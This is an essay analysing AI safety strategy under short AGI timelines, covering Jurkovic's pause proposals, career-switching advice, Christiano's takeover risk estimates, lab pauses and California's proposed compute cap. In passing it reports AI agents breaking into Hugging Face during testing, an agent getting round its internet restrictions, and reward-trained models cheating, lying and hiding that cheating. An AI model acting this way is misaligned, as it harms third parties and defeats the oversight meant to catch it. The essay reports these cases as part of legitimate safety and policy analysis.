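The most detailed proposal is Nikola Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, published on 13 November 2026. Jurkovic tentatively puts the median date for superintelligence in early 2028 if nobody slows development, and expects AI to automate and speed up much of AI research during 2027. He relies mainly on METR's report, but also cites Ryan Greenblatt's observation that the *AI 2027* scenario does not reach the current level of speed-up until about March 2027. That puts real progress several months ahead of a scenario Jurkovic already considered extremely bullish.

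He allows that the leading company might solve alignment while AI is taking over its research. If it doesn't, he thinks that avoiding a catastrophe will often require a pause, or very aggressive pacing, within 6 to 12 months. That means between mid-May and mid-November 2027. He believes most non-technical people in AI safety are doing work that is unlikely to pay off by then, and wants them to switch to one of three campaigns:

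- persuading the labs to pause or slow sharply without waiting for governments;
- lobbying California for a law or executive order with the same effect;
- lobbying Congress or the Trump administration, but only if there is an incident within six months about ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

He recommends that outside technical groups measure how fast AI is improving, how much of the research AI does and how companies divide up their computing power. Without those measurements, nobody could check whether a company was keeping to a pause. He also wants outsiders to work inside the labs, investigating incidents, misaligned behaviour and hidden capabilities. He thinks lab staff should give these groups as much access and time as they need.

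Jurkovic would keep some people working on how to align and control AI, especially the first automated researchers, in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway. People inside a lab can also push it to make some sacrifices for safety, such as giving up computing power or keeping models' written reasoning readable enough to monitor.

This is better advice for the next few people than for the whole field. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) cites Jurkovic's estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California, so adding one capable lobbyist could make a real difference. But if returns are logarithmic and the staff grew to 150, the next person would add a tenth as much. Jurkovic's median also leaves about a 50% chance of a date after early 2028, in which case slower work could still help.

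### Changing jobs for 2027

On 22 October, before METR's report came out, 80,000 Hours (2026) published similar advice for lab staff in Rob Wiblin's *AI lab staff: Has your project been overtaken by events?* Wiblin told them to ask whether their current project was their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement or to stop it going badly wrong, and to move immediately if it wasn't.

A project can be useful and on schedule and still fail this test. Moving within a company is fairly easy, so the advice suits lab staff better than most people. It works less well when members of one team apply it separately, because a monitoring project that needs four people may collapse if one of them leaves for slightly better work.

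On 30 November, Rodriguez extended the call to people outside AI safety in *It's still up to us in 2027*. She thinks AI could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. She asked listeners, including those working on global health and animal welfare, to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. 80,000 Hours had made AGI its main focus in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), but Rodriguez says she used to hedge when people asked her whether to switch.

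Rodriguez's recommendations draw on the views of Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on short timelines. Zabel thinks most people should influence AI companies, work on policy that can move very fast, or do safety research that produces useful results quickly. Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders and also funds some of the groups she recommends.

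Zabel argues for hurrying by calculating how much useful time a delay would take away. If a year is left and switching takes three months, nine useful months remain, and waiting one month loses a ninth of them, or 11%. But the result depends heavily on how long switching takes. If it takes nine months, a month's delay loses a third of the useful time, and if it takes twelve, there is no useful time left. An experienced outside hire could easily take a year to become useful at a lab. So the call to hurry makes most sense for people who could contribute almost at once, such as an experienced lobbyist or a security engineer.

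Rodriguez acknowledges that switching may not work. Advisers at 80,000 Hours find that many people drop out once they see how much effort it takes. Someone could leave a good job in global health and never find a safety post. Applying before resigning avoids most of that risk.

Zabel also thinks that how lab employees speak up may matter more than anything else they do there, and that it will matter only until AI can do their jobs. Speaking up may be risky, though. In other posts that autumn, Wiblin wrote that OpenAI had fired three staff who were trying to keep its models monitorable, and criticised AI companies for new clauses restricting what employees can say.

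### Christiano's case for slowing down now

Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion but relies less on a date. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In three Hinton Lectures in November, speaking only for himself, he said there was a high risk that AI systems pursuing their own goals would take control from people within three years. He thinks some of this risk falls in the next 6 to 12 months, but much of it later.

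If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50%. He hopes for better odds, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic precautions. He acknowledges that no model or set of past cases supports a particular figure, and that someone else might say 10% or 90%.

His main evidence is that companies train models by rewarding high scores, and the resulting models sometimes cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. Punishing the cheating can teach a model to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, although the agents didn't come to see people as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely.

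Christiano thinks AI companies should probably slow down now, until the world has the security, governance and risk management to stop at a more dangerous moment. If companies will tolerate only one long pause, it might be better to save it until AI can help most with safety research. But they would have to recognise that moment and be able to stop, which seems optimistic given that Anthropic couldn't tell for certain whether it had crossed its own early-warning threshold.

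### What the labs did in 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models learn by trial and error.

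In September OpenAI went further, saying it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also withdrew the planned GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. But at about the same time it released GPT-6.1 Sol and marketed it as approaching Astra's quality at a much lower price, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #188*. By late November it had also released another version of Astra, according to *AI #196*.

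Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more ambitious plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

| Decision | Effect on the pace of AI progress |
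|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | A delay of about two weeks in part of one company's training |
| Anthropic's paused environments | Probably small, because the pause covered only some environments |
| OpenAI's September pause | Larger in scope, but too short to hold up new models for long |
| OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra | A later release, with little effect on research if staff kept using the model |
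| Anthropic's transfer of about 150 engineers | None directly, since it only redirected staff |
| Embedded evaluators | None directly, but they would make a slowdown easier to check |
| Amodei's call for coordinated pacing | None until companies or governments agree on a pace |

Even if every company had stopped all training for two weeks, Jurkovic's median would have moved by only about two weeks. The pauses were mainly useful for fixing particular safety problems. That is a good reason to pause, but the pauses don't give a three-year research project time to finish.

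Coordinated pacing could achieve much more. According to Mowshowitz, the voluntary accord that the big AI companies signed at the White House in September gave them permission to meet and agree on safety standards. In late November OpenAI proposed tracking the pace by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It published figures showing how its models' perplexity had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. This metric would cover only the first stage of training. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make rapid progress through reinforcement learning, so an agreement would need other measures as well.

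Many people at the labs seem to want a slowdown. In *The Curve Bends You*, about an October conference on AI, Mowshowitz writes that labs plan to fix the practical problems of today's models and then hand alignment research to AI, but are terrified that progress is too fast for them to finish the fixes first. He considers this plan close to the worst possible, even if they have enough time for it.

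### California's proposals

California's new AI safety recommendations may be the most important development since mid-November. Ben AI Safety (2026), in *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence*, dates them to 18 November. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, calls them much stronger than anything he has seen another government propose. Under them, the state could order an emergency shutdown, license independent evaluators to examine every large AI company, and cap the share of computing power that a company uses for AI research done by AI. Companies would have to report that share every quarter.

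The cap is the part that would directly slow AI development, and how much it would do so depends on how legislators define it. Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives rough estimates. If AI did nearly all the research labour and a cap halved that labour, progress would run at about 68% of its former speed. If the cap also covered computing power for experiments and halved it, progress would run at 50%. Wiblin warns that a loose definition would let companies relabel research to avoid the cap.

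None of this is law, and the legislature doesn't return until 7 December. Wiblin thinks measures to delay recursive self-improvement have to be in place within three to six months, or nine at most, which would be about September 2027. Under the usual timetable, a law California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028.

There are two main ways to go faster. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats, so they could pass one alone if few of them objected, though the strongest rules would be harder to pass. The governor could instead call a special session, in which a simple majority is enough, but the law would take effect only about three months after the session ended. To have it in force by June, legislators would need to finish by early March. Moses adds that an executive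 order, a budget bill or emergency powers might also be quick enough.

The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. But when he welcomed the recommendations, he named the standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown power, and did not mention the cap. California would also need staff who understand how companies train frontier models, and Wiblin says there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every lab in depth. A law could therefore take effect on time and still do little in its first few months.

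### Those who reject a slowdown

President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). The federal position may be shifting, since Rodriguez reports that Trump has also claimed to be working with Xi Jinping on joint guardrails. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry doesn't need to slow down together, and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

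Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, sees safety as an engineering problem and expects the labs to solve it. Mowshowitz notes that Huang becomes much more cautious when asked to suppose the labs can't, because he comes from chipmaking, where a product has to work every time.

Engineers find and fix most faults without stopping a whole industry. Delaying individual products could be enough if companies catch dangerous behaviour before it does serious harm and the danger comes mainly from releasing a model. Christiano's evidence casts doubt on the first condition, since a model that learns to cheat more cleverly still has the fault but hides it. The Hugging Face attack casts doubt on the second, because the agents did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them.

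### The cost of planning for the wrong year

Jurkovic's own forecasts show how far a deadline can move. His 2024 post *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* assumed a median of 2027 for AGI. In February 2026 he moved the median to the end of 2029 because his predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too bullish and AI had affected the world less than he expected. On 17 November, in another note on the post, he moved the median back to around the end of 2027. Someone who planned by his median would have had almost four years left in February and about 13 months left in November.

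Suppose a team is one year into a three-year project at the end of 2026. It spends 2027 on urgent short-term work, then returns to the project because transformative AI is now forecast to arrive later. By then it has lost a third of its earlier progress, since some people have left and the others have to relearn the code. It will finish around the end of April 2030 instead of December 2028. The short-term work may have been worth that delay, but a team that changes course every time the forecast changes will be delayed repeatedly.

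Mowshowitz worries that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a serious possibility. He also hasn't seen any plan that would probably make superintelligence go well if somebody built it that year, which supports Jurkovic's emphasis on buying time. In *AI #194*, he tells readers to prepare both for a chaotic 2027 and for a mostly normal life in 2029. He points out that people who keep revising a well-calibrated forecast will usually see the event happen later than the earliest median they gave.

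He expects critics to use a quiet 2027 to dismiss AI safety altogether. He would accept losing some credibility, but only about as much as Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others were 99% sure Clinton would win. Credibility matters for Jurkovic's campaigns because lobbyists may need the same legislators again in 2028. Lobbyists would do better to tell legislators that superintelligence could arrive in 2027 than to say it will arrive then.

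Planning for only one or two years can also lead to burnout. Rodriguez says she would like to work normal hours next year and think about having a second child, but won't. Mowshowitz wrote in October that he was exhausted and needed a holiday. Two people's accounts don't show how common this is, but burnout can cancel out the gains from overwork. Suppose someone does one and a half times the normal amount of work in 2027, then burns out and takes six months off. By mid-2028 she has done no more than a colleague who kept a steady pace. If there is also a one in five chance that she never returns, her expected total by the end of 2035 is 7.5 years of work, compared with the colleague's nine.

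### If transformative AI came in 2035

Transformative AI might not arrive until 2035, and a planner can't treat that as a remote possibility. In *My AI Opinions*, written in June 2026, Scott Alexander gave AI a 25% chance of being intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. *Monday AI Radar 18* gives Toby Ord's 80% range for transformative AI as 3 to 100 years. METR's report, which came after both forecasts, is a reason to move them earlier, but probably not to rule out 2035.

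If transformative AI arrives in 2035 because Jurkovic's campaigns slowed it, he would have little to regret. The case where it would have taken until 2035 anyway is a harder test of his advice.

| Advice | Likely regret if AI would have taken until 2035 anyway |
|---|---|
| Measure AI progress and the use of computing power | Little, since methods and records stay useful even as tests need replacing |
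| Investigate incidents inside labs | Little, because trained evaluators take years to develop |
| Pass a law in California quickly | Some if haste leads to bad drafting, though legislators could amend it |
| Work on control of the first automated researchers | Some, because particular methods would go out of date |
| Campaign for an immediate pause | More, through lost credibility and delayed benefits from AI |
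| Abandon training or a long project | Possibly the most, because it is hard to reverse |

Jurkovic's technical recommendations are therefore sound, because they would be useful on almost any timeline. His advice to non-technical people is riskier, particularly for those who would have to give up something they couldn't easily restart.

Even so, the regret may be smaller than it seems. Suppose a student has two years left in her doctorate at the start of 2027. She could leave and begin safety work immediately, or finish and be 40% more effective afterwards. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2035, leaving gives her nine years of work, while finishing gives her seven years that are worth 9.8 at her original effectiveness. If it arrives at the end of 2027, leaving gives her one year of work and finishing gives her none.

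If those are the only two possible dates, she should leave when the chance of the early one is above 44%. If work is worth three times as much in the early case, the threshold falls to 21%. But if it would take her a year to find a post, she would contribute nothing by the end of 2027 whether she left or finished, so finishing is clearly better.

The field also needs some people to keep working on plans that take longer. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, AI research in the scenario would have been fully automated in 2030. Three of the six authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, two years before the deal in their scenario. Lifland, as Mowshowitz quotes him, now favours an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement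 afterwards. That order works only if somebody has worked out how to verify the agreement by the time the pause begins to weaken, and people who spend all of 2027 campaigning for the pause won't have time to do that.
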